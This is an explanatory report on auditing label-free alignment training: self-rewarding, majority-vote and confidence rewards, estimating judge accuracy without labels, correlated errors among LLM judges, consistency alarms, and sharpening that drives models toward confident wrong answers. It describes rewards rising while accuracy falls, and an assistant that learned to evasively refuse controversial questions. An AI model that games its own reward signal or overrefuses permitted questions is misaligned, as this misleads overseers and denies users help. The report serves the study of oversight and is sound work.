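# Auditing AI Alignment Methods That Use No Labels: Why It Is Hard and How Side Effects Are Found

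## How models are trained on preferences without outside labels

A large language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any document, whether the advice in it is good or bad. Developers train the model further to answer questions usefully and decline to help with harm. Much of this later training uses comparisons between answers.

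Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice that stood on the counter overnight is safe to eat, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is to throw the rice away. Answer B is that the rice is fine once the user reheats it thoroughly. Answer A is right, because some bacteria in cooked rice make a toxin that survives reheating. A person who knows about the toxin marks A as better. The prompt, the two answers and the mark form a preference pair. The mark is a gold label, which is an outside judgement of an output that training treats as correct. Gold labels can come from a person, a reference answer or an automatic checker.

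People cannot mark every answer a model will write, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They train it on a large set of answer pairs in which people have marked the better answer, until it scores new answers roughly as those people would. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the next step, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A shorter method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Both methods need a preference signal, which indicates which answer in a pair is better.

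Human preference labels are slow and expensive to collect, and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of them, according to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The model can supply the labels instead. If it picks one of two answers and training then treats that answer as the better one, its choice is a pseudo-label, a label that the model produces and then learns from. A label-free method trains a model on preferences without any outside judgement of individual outputs.

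The model may pick wrongly, and adding more pseudo-labels does not fully correct this. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work out the error that comes from training on pseudo-labels as though they were true. Part of it is random noise, which shrinks as pseudo-labels accumulate. The rest is bias, the gap between what the labeller prefers and what people prefer, which more pseudo-labels do not reduce. For example, a model that favours reheating will label a thousand more rice questions the same way.

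### Five sources of a signal

The oldest idea in this family of methods is to have a model judge outputs against written principles. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trained it on the rewrites. The model then wrote two answers to each of many harmful prompts, and a model chose, in a multiple-choice format, the one that better fitted a principle from a short list. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels. People still labelled answers for helpfulness, so only the harmlessness half of the method is label-free.

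In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model, Llama 2 70B, to both write and grade answers. It wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer three times, out of 5, using a written rubric. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a preference pair for DPO, and the improved model repeated the process. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% to 20.44%. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds on this approach but compares answers in pairs instead of grading them. It rewards each answer for the share of comparisons it wins, and each verdict for agreeing with the overall ranking. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general questions, from 52.37% to 59.90%.

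Written principles are also still in use. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to rank responses. The prompt for such a ranking can be simple. One in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) contains the whole constitution, several candidate answers, and a request for two or three sentences on which answer is best, followed by its number.

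The majority-vote reward relies on agreement among sampled answers and needs no principles. The model answers the rice question twenty times, software finds the most common answer, and every response that gives it earns a reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method requires answers that a program can match against each other, so it is well suited to mathematics problems with a final number and poorly to open-ended advice.

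A model's confidence can be used as a training reward even when the model writes only one answer. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training can reward answers made of words it gave high probability. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) caution that a probable answer is not necessarily correct. Confidence rewards have shown gains in mathematics but may not work as well on other tasks. When Ou and colleagues trained the same starting model with one, it scored 52.11% on AlpacaEval 2.0, slightly below its score before training.

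A model's probabilities can also replace a stated judgment. In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) wrote two opposed instructions, one demanding strict ethical conduct and one permitting any content. For each answer, they divided its probability under the strict instruction by its probability under the permissive one. If the ratio is four for answer A and two for answer B, the method prefers A. The method, called DLMA, falls between those that use a model's confidence and those that use written principles. They tested it on harmlessness and helpfulness.

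Consistency rewards assume that some changes to a prompt should not change the answer. A user might reword a question to ask about "leftover rice from last night", or add that a grandmother ate such rice all her life. Training rewards the model for answering as it did before the rewording or the pressure. Co-Reward, a method that He and colleagues review, combines this with voting. A response earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to a paraphrase. *Self-CTRL* (2026) applies the same idea by rewarding agreement between the rules a model states and the way it behaves.

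The last source is a search for labels that fit together. An algorithm tries different assignments of "true" and "false" to a batch of unlabelled statements, looking for one in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict. For example, if "reheating makes overnight rice safe" is true, then "the toxin in overnight rice survives reheating" must be false. However, both labels can be wrong and still fit together.

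### Where human judgement still enters

Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that learning without labels can still involve human supervision. The paper concerns computer vision, where many methods learn from unlabelled photographs that people took and selected. In an image search for "cup", many of the cups have their handles towards the right, and a model that learns from such pictures learns that bias. People also choose what the model should ignore. Training a vision system to treat a picture and its mirror image as the same is sensible for most objects but harmful for road signs.

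Consistency training on language models involves the same choice. Somebody has to decide that the remark about the grandmother is irrelevant but that a remark about the kitchen being near freezing is relevant. If they wrongly treat a remark as irrelevant, the model learns to ignore something it should have used.

Lao argues that because every learning system rests on human choices, authors should list those choices, and offers a checklist for doing so. This responds to the objection that such choices make the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning mostly a matter of words. Listing the choices seems right for auditing, since any of them might have caused an unwanted change.

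The prompts are one such place, and training gives no direct signal about behaviour they don't cover. Bai and colleagues took their prompts from crowdworkers whose task was to get a model to give harmful replies. In *Thomson* (2026), a project on training models to suit national values, human experts gathered contested issues from over 100 countries, a model turned them into policies for good answers, and people reviewed some of the policies.

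Principles have even more influence, because one sentence can determine thousands of pseudo-labels. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles, about ten in all, "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way". The rubric of Yuan and colleagues gives a point to answers clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective. This preference is a matter of taste, and training passes it on to the model with the rest of the rubric. The survey by Yang and colleagues classifies judging by written criteria as human-grounded evaluation and reserves "beyond human evaluation" for signals such as confidence and agreement.

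A model has already learned from people before label-free training starts. People wrote nearly all of the text that shaped its opinions, and many models have also had some human feedback. Yuan and colleagues began training their self-rewarding model with 3,200 human-written examples of good answers. They added 1,630 examples of grading, keeping only those whose scores ranked the answers as human annotators had. The model therefore learned to judge partly from human preferences.

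Some training settings express the developers' preferences, such as how much an answer's length should matter. Model judges tend to favour long answers, so Ou and colleagues count a comparison only when the two answers are within about 20% of each other in length, and give a larger reward when the shorter one wins. Other settings affect how long training stays useful. Experiments by He and colleagues varied four of them across five agreement and confidence rewards, on mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Nearly every combination eventually made the model worse, and the settings mainly determined when. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 training steps.

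The same training run can count as a success or a failure depending on when somebody stops it, and the best moment is hard to recognise without outside judgements. Yuan and colleagues used no human labels at this step, but they did rely on an outside judge. They saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, another company's model, compare each copy's answers with those of the previous copy on 253 test prompts.

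### What an auditor has to find out

An audit examines a trained model, or its training signal, to find out how the model's behaviour changed. Label-free training produces plenty of evidence about how often a model agrees with itself, but little about how often it is right. Suppose that 12 of the model's 20 answers to the rice question agree with each other before training and 19 do afterwards, so that its agreement with itself rises from 60% to 95%. If every answer is either "throw it away" or "reheat it", accuracy on this prompt has either risen from 60% to 95% or fallen from 40% to 5%. An auditor can't tell which from the agreement figure or from a chart of the majority-vote reward, because both would look the same in either case.

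In experiments by He and colleagues, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell. They could detect the fall because mathematics problems have answer keys. Prompts about how to treat a distressed user have none, so this check isn't possible for them.

An auditor first asks whether the intended behaviour improved, and answering requires a standard from outside the training loop. Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers' comparisons, while Ou and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is cheaper but may share some of the trained model's preferences.

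A good result on the intended behaviour does not show whether training changed anything else. A side effect is a change in behaviour that training caused but its designers did not intend. In Anthropic's work before *Constitutional AI*, for example, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The assistant learned to refuse many controversial questions, and after one objectionable question it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Those labels came from people, so side effects are not unique to label-free training. But label-free training removes the human-judged answers in which somebody might have noticed the pattern.

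Further training can improve a model for reasons unrelated to what the signal rewards. Yang and colleagues cite work in which random rewards raised scores in some settings. To check whether the signal caused an improvement, an auditor can compare the model with one trained the same way but without the signal. On a safety benchmark, with GPT-4 as judge, DLMA's smaller model beat the Llama 2 model in 55% of comparisons and lost 8%. Against a version of the method without the probability score, it won 30%, lost 17% and tied the rest. The score helped, but much of the gain over Llama 2 probably came from the opposed instructions used to produce the pairs. An auditor who compared only the starting and finished models would have attributed the whole gain to the score.

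## What unlabelled outputs can and cannot show

In the rice example, a model that agreed with itself 95% of the time could have been right 95% of the time or 5% of the time, and sampling more answers would not show which. To estimate accuracy from unlabelled answers, an auditor must assume something about how models make mistakes, and the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption.

### The mirror problem

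Suppose three judges, which can be people, language models or any other source of verdicts, mark 1,000 statements as true or false, and nobody has an answer key. One possible explanation of their verdicts is that 600 of the statements are true and the judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. A second explanation reverses every label, so that 400 statements are true and the judges are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) points out that error rates and true labels therefore cannot be determined from the verdicts alone. The search for labels that fit together, described in the previous section, has the same problem whenever the reversed labels fit together just as well.

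The usual solution is to assume that most judges are right more often than not. Software often starts from this assumption. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, begin their calculation from the majority vote, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses majority votes to decide which way round the labels go. Wullschleger and colleagues argue that a reversed solution is likely only when more than half the labels are wrong. Assuming that most labels are right is safe when people label photographs of animals, but less safe for questions with a popular wrong answer.

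Majority voting also needs a stronger assumption than it seems to, because the judge must be right more than half the time on both right and wrong answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studies a language model that judges the same answer many times. The paper's statistical model requires a weaker condition, that the judge accept right answers more often than it accepts wrong ones. The smallest language model in the experiments met this condition but not the one for majority voting, because it accepted about 88% of right answers and about 79% of wrong ones. If it judged a typical wrong answer a hundred times, it would accept the answer most of the time.

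Logical rules can sometimes distinguish a correct set of labels from its exact reverse. Platanios and colleagues worked with a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal". A phrase can be neither a city nor an animal, but it can't be both. Reversing all the labels would turn every "neither" into "both", so the rule excludes the reversed labels. With rules like this, their method estimated accuracies to within a few percentage points on four datasets. Alignment labels offer fewer such rules, because an answer can be both helpful and harmful, or neither.

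### Estimating accuracy from agreement

An auditor can estimate how accurate the judges are from how often they agree, assuming that the judges are better than chance and that their errors are independent. Independence means that a mistake by one judge doesn't make another judge more likely to be wrong about the same statement.

Call the judges' accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃. On a true-or-false question, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. The first two therefore agree at the rate

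a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives a simpler form:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 measures a judge's edge over guessing. It is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect judge. The agreement rate between two judges gives the product of their edges. Three judges form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three edges.

With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the first and second judges agree on 74% of statements, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. An auditor sees only these three rates. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, which are the products of each pair's edges. The auditor then multiplies the two products that involve the first judge and divides by the third, which gives 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64. This is the square of the first judge's edge, so the edge is 0.8 and the accuracy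 is 0.9. The same steps recover 0.8 and 0.7 for the others. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the first judge's accuracy 0.1, as in the mirror image described earlier.

The idea goes back at least to 1979, when the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate doctors' error rates without knowing the right diagnoses. Their method starts with provisional answers and uses them to estimate how often each doctor confuses one diagnosis with another. It then uses those error rates to weight the doctors' votes and improve the answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle. It also assumes that the doctors' errors are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) handles larger groups of judges with a method similar to the three-judge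 calculation. The covariance of each pair of judges is again the product of two numbers, one for each judge.

The simple formula above also assumes that each judge is equally accurate on true and false statements. Two judges who say "true" to nearly everything will both get most false statements wrong, and that alone will make their errors overlap. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) therefore gives each judge a separate accuracy for each label. If the judges' errors are independent, an exact solution still exists, but so does its mirror image, and the paper concludes that somebody must always decide which of the two is correct.

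Wullschleger and colleagues adapt a different approach from exam design. An item response model gives each labeller an ability and each item a difficulty. In its simplest version, the chance of a right label depends on ability minus difficulty. They tested such models on six crowd-labelled datasets, comparing estimates made without the true answers to estimates made with them. The ability estimates matched well on all but one dataset, but the difficulty estimates were less reliable. They did not test language models as judges. Allowing for difficulty also does not solve the basic problem, because an item that everyone gets wrong produces the same votes as an easy item that everyone gets right.

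### When judges share mistakes

If all three judges fall for the same misconception on 20% of the statements and behave as before on the rest, their true accuracies fall to 0.72, 0.64 and 0.56. Their agreement rates rise to about 79%, 73% and 70%, because they always agree when they share a mistake. From these rates, the calculation gives accuracies of about 0.91, 0.85 and 0.78, which are higher than its earlier estimates even though the judges have become much less accurate.

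The agreement rates would be identical if all three judges had been right on that 20% of statements. In that case the estimates would be nearly correct:

| Judge | Estimate from agreement | True accuracy if the shared answers are wrong | True accuracy if the shared answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Third | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

A fourth judge allows a partial test of whether the judges' errors are independent. Each trio that includes the first judge gives a separate estimate of that judge's accuracy, and the estimates should match if the errors are independent. Suppose the fourth judge shares the same misconception and is right on 60% of the other statements. The three estimates for the first judge are then about 0.91, 0.90 and 0.88. With enough statements, an auditor could tell from the mismatch that the errors are not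 independent. But all three estimates are far from the true 0.72, and the mismatch would be the same if the shared answers were right. According to *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024), stronger correlation can produce impossible estimates, such as accuracies above 1 or complex numbers. These would warn the auditor of a problem, but the estimates in this example all look plausible.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if an auditor assumes nothing about how the judges' errors depend on each other, any set of verdicts is compatible with any share of true statements, from none to all. Their one-line proof is that the verdicts might be unrelated to the truth, so that true and false statements receive each pattern of votes equally often and the votes carry no information about how many statements are true. Assuming that true statements get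 at least as many "true" votes as false ones doesn't help, since the numbers could still be equal. Without further assumptions, a valid 95% confidence interval for the share of true statements must on average cover at least 95% of the range from 0 to 1, however many statements the judges mark. Error rates measured on some labelled examples do narrow the range.

This is a worst case, and most real judges' answers bear some relation to the truth. How far an auditor can trust agreement therefore depends on how much real models' errors overlap.

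### How often language models make the same mistakes

Different language models' errors overlap a great deal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give about 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even when these had different makers and designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between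 the two.

A model that judges another model's answers will mark a mistake as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, judge models overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

Their measure shows what happens when two models are both wrong, but not whether they are wrong together unusually often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that covers both. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest possible difference. Independent models score 0 and models that always agree score 1. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer, but a simple version works for plain verdicts. The first two judges in the example above, who share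 a misconception, would score about 0.53.

Goel and colleagues applied the score to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty did not seem to explain much of this trend. If the trend continues, replacing a panel's judges with newer, more accurate models will also make the judges less independent of one another.

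An auditor cannot calculate this score on unlabelled prompts, because it requires the models' true accuracies. The best an auditor can do is measure the overlap on labelled questions and hope it is similar on unlabelled prompts.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what the overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

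9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

By the same formula, a panel of any size with this correlation would be worth at most about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best single member on 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The nine gave the same verdict on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of those, an error rate of 9.1%, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. Measures of disagreement cannot pick out those 29 items because, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* notes, a standard measure of how divided a panel is equals zero for every unanimous verdict, right or wrong.

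More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. The Dawid-Skene method scored 70.7% on this dataset, slightly worse than a simple majority vote, and did slightly better than a majority vote on another. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

The difficulty of the items explains little of why the judges fail together. When Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, it accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or about 13% with a finer measure. Even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes, so the shared "errors" are not all reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Human labellers seem to be more independent. Kohli estimated that ten of them were worth between four and six votes, although this treats all the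 labellers as interchangeable.

Most of this evidence comes from classification and multiple-choice questions. The test closest to alignment is Kohli's experiment on RewardBench, a benchmark where judges choose the better of two answers to a prompt. The nine models were 92.7% accurate but were worth only 2.0 independent votes. Kohli's panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stronger models have since replaced.

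Label-free training often relies on something weaker than a panel, such as a majority-vote reward that takes all its votes from a single model. Chen and colleagues warn that answers from repeatedly prompting one model may share the same systematic errors, so twenty matching answers may provide little more evidence than one.

### Contradictions as evidence of error

Some mistakes are visible without an answer key. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia under one wording of a question and Melbourne under another, at least one answer is wrong. (Both are, since the capital is Canberra.)

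Suppose an auditor asks 1,000 questions like this in two wordings each, and 80 pairs of answers contradict each other. Every contradictory pair contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 80 of the 2,000 answers, or 4%, are wrong. All 2,000 could be wrong, because the 920 consistent pairs might each repeat a wrong answer and the other 80 might each contain two different wrong answers. With yes-or-no questions, one answer in each contradictory pair has to be right, but the maximum number of wrong answers only falls to 1,920.

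A lower bound on the number of errors is still useful, especially where people cannot judge the answers themselves. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for models that outperform their human evaluators. In its tests, a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse over time, although a record can only improve. A model acting as a judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

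The bail case is the most relevant to alignment. An auditor can object to the decision without knowing whether the defendant should get bail, using only the rule that a worse criminal record shouldn't improve the chance of getting it. Somebody has to choose that rule, just as somebody has to decide which changes to a prompt consistency training should teach a model to ignore. Consistency training can also weaken the check, because the model will contradict itself less whether its answers have become more accurate or it has only learned to repeat its mistakes. The auditor should therefore use consistency rules that were not part of the model's training.

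Disagreement between judges can also prove that something is wrong, and Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues built an alarm that uses this. The auditor sets a standard, for example that every judge must be right more than half the time on each label. The alarm tries every possible count of true and false items in the unknown answer key. If no count would let all the judges meet the standard, at least one of them has failed it.

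They tried this on three language models that graded another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as wrong, so it can have caught more than half of the wrong answers only if there were at most 53. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 answers as right, so it can have recognised more than half of the right answers only if there were at most 93. But 53 and 93 add up to 146, which is less than 281, so the auditor can tell from these counts, without any labels, that the two models cannot both have met the standard.

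The answer key shows that both graders had failed. Mistral Large caught 26 of the 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 21 of the 44 right ones. The auditor could not have told from the alarm which model was at fault. The alarm also did not go off when the auditor paired GPT-4 Turbo with the third grader, Claude Haiku, although GPT-4 Turbo fell just short of the standard.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the alarm to judges who choose between answer A, answer B and a tie. In its example of 25 comparisons, one judge chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, and the other chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. According to *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), the alarm goes off for any standard above about 46% accuracy on every label. That threshold is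 too low. If the answer key had 7 As, 13 Bs and 5 ties, the first judge could have got 5 As, 10 Bs and 5 ties right, and the second 4 As, 13 Bs and 3 ties, which is more than half of each label for both judges.

The counts prove that at least one grader was right no more than two-thirds of the time on at least one label. If both graders had done better than that on every label, there could have been at most 5 As, 14 Bs and 4 ties, a total of 23, which is fewer than the number of comparisons they graded. Judged against the votes of human experts, one grader identified just 1 of 7 ties. An alarm based on counts can therefore miss severe failures unless the auditor sets a demanding standard.

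Corrada-Emmanuel notes that when judges agree completely, an auditor cannot rule out any evaluation of them, including that all of them are wrong. If an alarm of this kind doesn't go off, that is weak evidence that the judges are good, because language models' errors overlap so much. An alarm that does go off is also ambiguous on alignment questions, because it proves only that no answer key exists under which every judge meets the standard. Human experts agreed with each other on about 80% of the comparisons in the dataset behind this example, so the problem may lie with the questions rather than the judges.

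## How agreement and confidence rewards amplify existing behaviour

A majority-vote reward makes the model's most common answer more likely, even though agreement may be weak evidence that the answer is right. The model then favours that answer more strongly in the next vote, and after enough rounds it gives the same answer nearly every time, whether or not it is right. Training that makes already likely outputs more likely is called sharpening. It explains much of what happens to models trained on their own votes or confidence, but not everything, because some of these models go on to solve problems that they had mostly been getting wrong.

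### Three rewards as formulas

For each response y, the majority-vote reward is

r(y) = 1 if y gives the most common answer, and 0 if it does not

The most common answer does not need more than half the votes. In four mathematics problems that He and colleagues traced through training, the most common answers started with between 7% and 15% of the votes.

Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it wrote. Let p₁ be the probability of the first word, p₂ the probability of the second word given the first, and so on up to the last word, with probability pₙ. One reward multiplies these probabilities:

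r(y) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Another averages their logarithms:

r(y) = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

The logarithm of a probability is never above 0, so the highest possible score is 0, which a response reaches only if the model gave every word a probability of 1. None of the three formulas includes the right answer.

### How a small lead becomes near certainty

Reinforcement learning often balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Call the strength of the penalty b. The best balance multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(r/b), where r is its reward, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Under a majority-vote reward, responses with the leading answer gain a factor of e^(1/b) and all others keep a factor of 1. If the leading answer had probability p, its new probability is

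p′ = p·e^(1/b) ÷ (p·e^(1/b) + 1 − p)

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers to the rice question say that reheating makes the rice safe, 35% correctly say to throw it away, and 25% say something else. With b = 1, the shares change as follows:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reheat it (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Throw it away (right) | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
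| Anything else | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The model initially gave the two main answers similar probabilities. Each step multiplies the ratio of those probabilities by e, or about 2.7, so a lead of 1.14 to 1 becomes more than 20 to 1 after three steps. The right answer would have gained in the same way if it had started with 40%.

He et al. prove that if this continues, the probability of the leading answer approaches 1. The full proof assumes that the same answer leads at every step and that each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the ideal one. The paper's main text requires only that the leading answer's probability keep rising, which is not enough because a probability can rise forever and still level off at 0.7. In their check on the four mathematics problems, with 1,024 responses per vote, the leading answer never changed, and after 50 steps it had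 between 98.5% and 99.8% of the votes.

This calculation measures the penalty from the model as it stood just before each step, so the reference moves along with training. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the reheating answer would stop at 0.64, because the best balance against a fixed reference doesn't change from one step to the next. A strong penalty of that kind could limit sharpening, but those used in practice tend to be weak. He and colleagues used no penalty in most of their experiments, and when they added one with a strength of 0.005, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They suggest that the penalty and the reward pull against each other and make training unstable. A simpler explanation is that at b = 0.005, the factor e^(1/b) in the formula is so large that the best balance is near certainty for almost any leading answer.

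The average-logarithm reward sharpens the model in a similar way. One ideal step raises the ratio between the probabilities of two n-word responses to the power 1 + 1/(b·n). If b·n = 1, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 4 times as likely after one step and 16 times after two. He et al. conclude that every reward of this family sharpens the model, but they only sketch a proof for confidence rewards. They also say that a separate analysis is needed for self-certainty, a confidence reward that favours next-word probabilities that are far from evenly spread.

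The table above assumes that the vote always picks the model's leading answer, the one it gives most often. A real vote uses only a handful of responses, so it can pick a different answer by chance. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate this sampling error from the case where the leading answer is itself wrong. Using more responses reduces sampling error, but when the leading answer is wrong, it also makes the vote more likely to pick that answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. A vote of 5 responses picks the right answer about 32% of the time, a vote of 25 about 15%, and a vote of 101 about 2%. Wang and colleagues note that without outside supervision, nobody can generally identify a wrong leading answer, let alone correct it.

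An outside check can sometimes keep majority-vote training from reinforcing a wrong answer. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second model turn each solution into a short program, run it, and give extra votes to solutions whose answers matched the program's output. They found that the most common answer was wrong more often on harder benchmarks, and that their method helped most on those benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, it raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 15.8% with plain majority-vote training to 20.8%.

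### Early gains and later collapse

The fall in accuracy under a rising majority-vote reward, described earlier, began only after some training. He and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, one with majority votes and the other with gold labels. On competition problems, the copy trained on votes at first did as well as or slightly better than the copy trained on gold labels.

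They report the same rise and fall for the other four rewards, although self-certainty produced little gain and no collapse with some settings. The most stable run lasted about 1,000 steps (rounds of sampling responses and training on them), or roughly four passes through the problems, before it collapsed. With 32 responses per vote, collapse came within 180 steps, while runs with 8 or fewer completed the first pass without collapsing. Splitting each round of votes into many small updates, so that most updates relied on votes from an older version of the model, caused collapse within 20 steps.

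The starting model also affected whether and how soon training collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A model of similar size that had already been trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, did not collapse in the same experiment. He and colleagues compared two sizes of model in each of two families, and the larger model collapsed sooner both times. Two pairs of small models are weak evidence about much larger ones, but they give no reason to expect that scale alone solves the problem.

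The rewards also failed in different ways. A reward that multiplies word probabilities favours short responses. If the model gives every word a probability of 0.9, a 10-word response scores 0.35 and a 20-word response scores 0.12. Training with this reward led to very brief answers.

Averaging removes that incentive but rewards the model for adding predictable words. A 20-word response in which every word has a probability of 0.9 has an average log probability of about −0.105. If the model adds 80 words of repetition, each with a probability of 0.99, the average rises to about −0.029. Models trained to lower the average uncertainty per word filled their responses with repeated text. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty declined more gradually, with fewer obvious signs in the text.

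To see what happens on a single problem, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems for 100 rounds, using the average-logarithm reward. In 22 of the 25 runs, training did not change whether the model's most likely answer was correct, but it made the model more confident in that answer. Two runs went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the most confident of the eight sampled responses was usually correct.

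They then trained on six problems where the most confident response was mostly wrong, and the model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. They take this as evidence that sharpening on one problem can help with another. However, the two test problems were the same two whose answers had gone from wrong to right in the earlier runs, so the model may solve them after almost any sharpening.

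Whether training collapsed also depended on the number of problems. Over a fixed 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Three repetitions with different random samples gave the same result. In one run with 32 problems, He and colleagues chose problems whose majority answer was wrong. The model became consistently wrong on those problems, but its accuracy on held-out competition problems improved.

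They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing how it handles others. The training algorithm may also contribute. It compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt, so once all the responses to a prompt agree, they earn the same reward and that prompt stops changing the model. This can happen quickly with a small set of problems.

Training on a small set of prompts can still collapse. Wang and colleagues trained five models on each of six benchmarks and recorded accuracy at the end of training rather than at its peak, since in practice nobody would know when to stop. Plain majority-vote training collapsed in 3 of the 30 combinations, and training with a confidence reward collapsed in 11. Two of the three majority-vote collapses came on the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems. Both models had answered fewer than 1% of those problems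 correctly before training, so their votes carried almost no information about the right answers.

### What sharpening leaves unexplained

A model might attempt 100 problems many times each, with 45% of its individual responses correct. Its most common answer is right on 60 of the problems and wrong on 40. If training makes the most common answer to each problem more frequent, independently of the other problems, accuracy should rise to about 60% and stay there. The model should get worse on problems where it was often right but a wrong answer was more common, and its gains on other problems should outweigh these losses. This explains the early rise in accuracy well.

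It does not explain a fall to almost nothing. That would require correct answers to lose their lead, which the theorem assumes cannot happen. So what happens on one problem must be affecting others. He et al. say sharpening causes the collapse when the model's confidence stops matching correctness, but their theorem doesn't show why this would happen on problems where the two had matched well.

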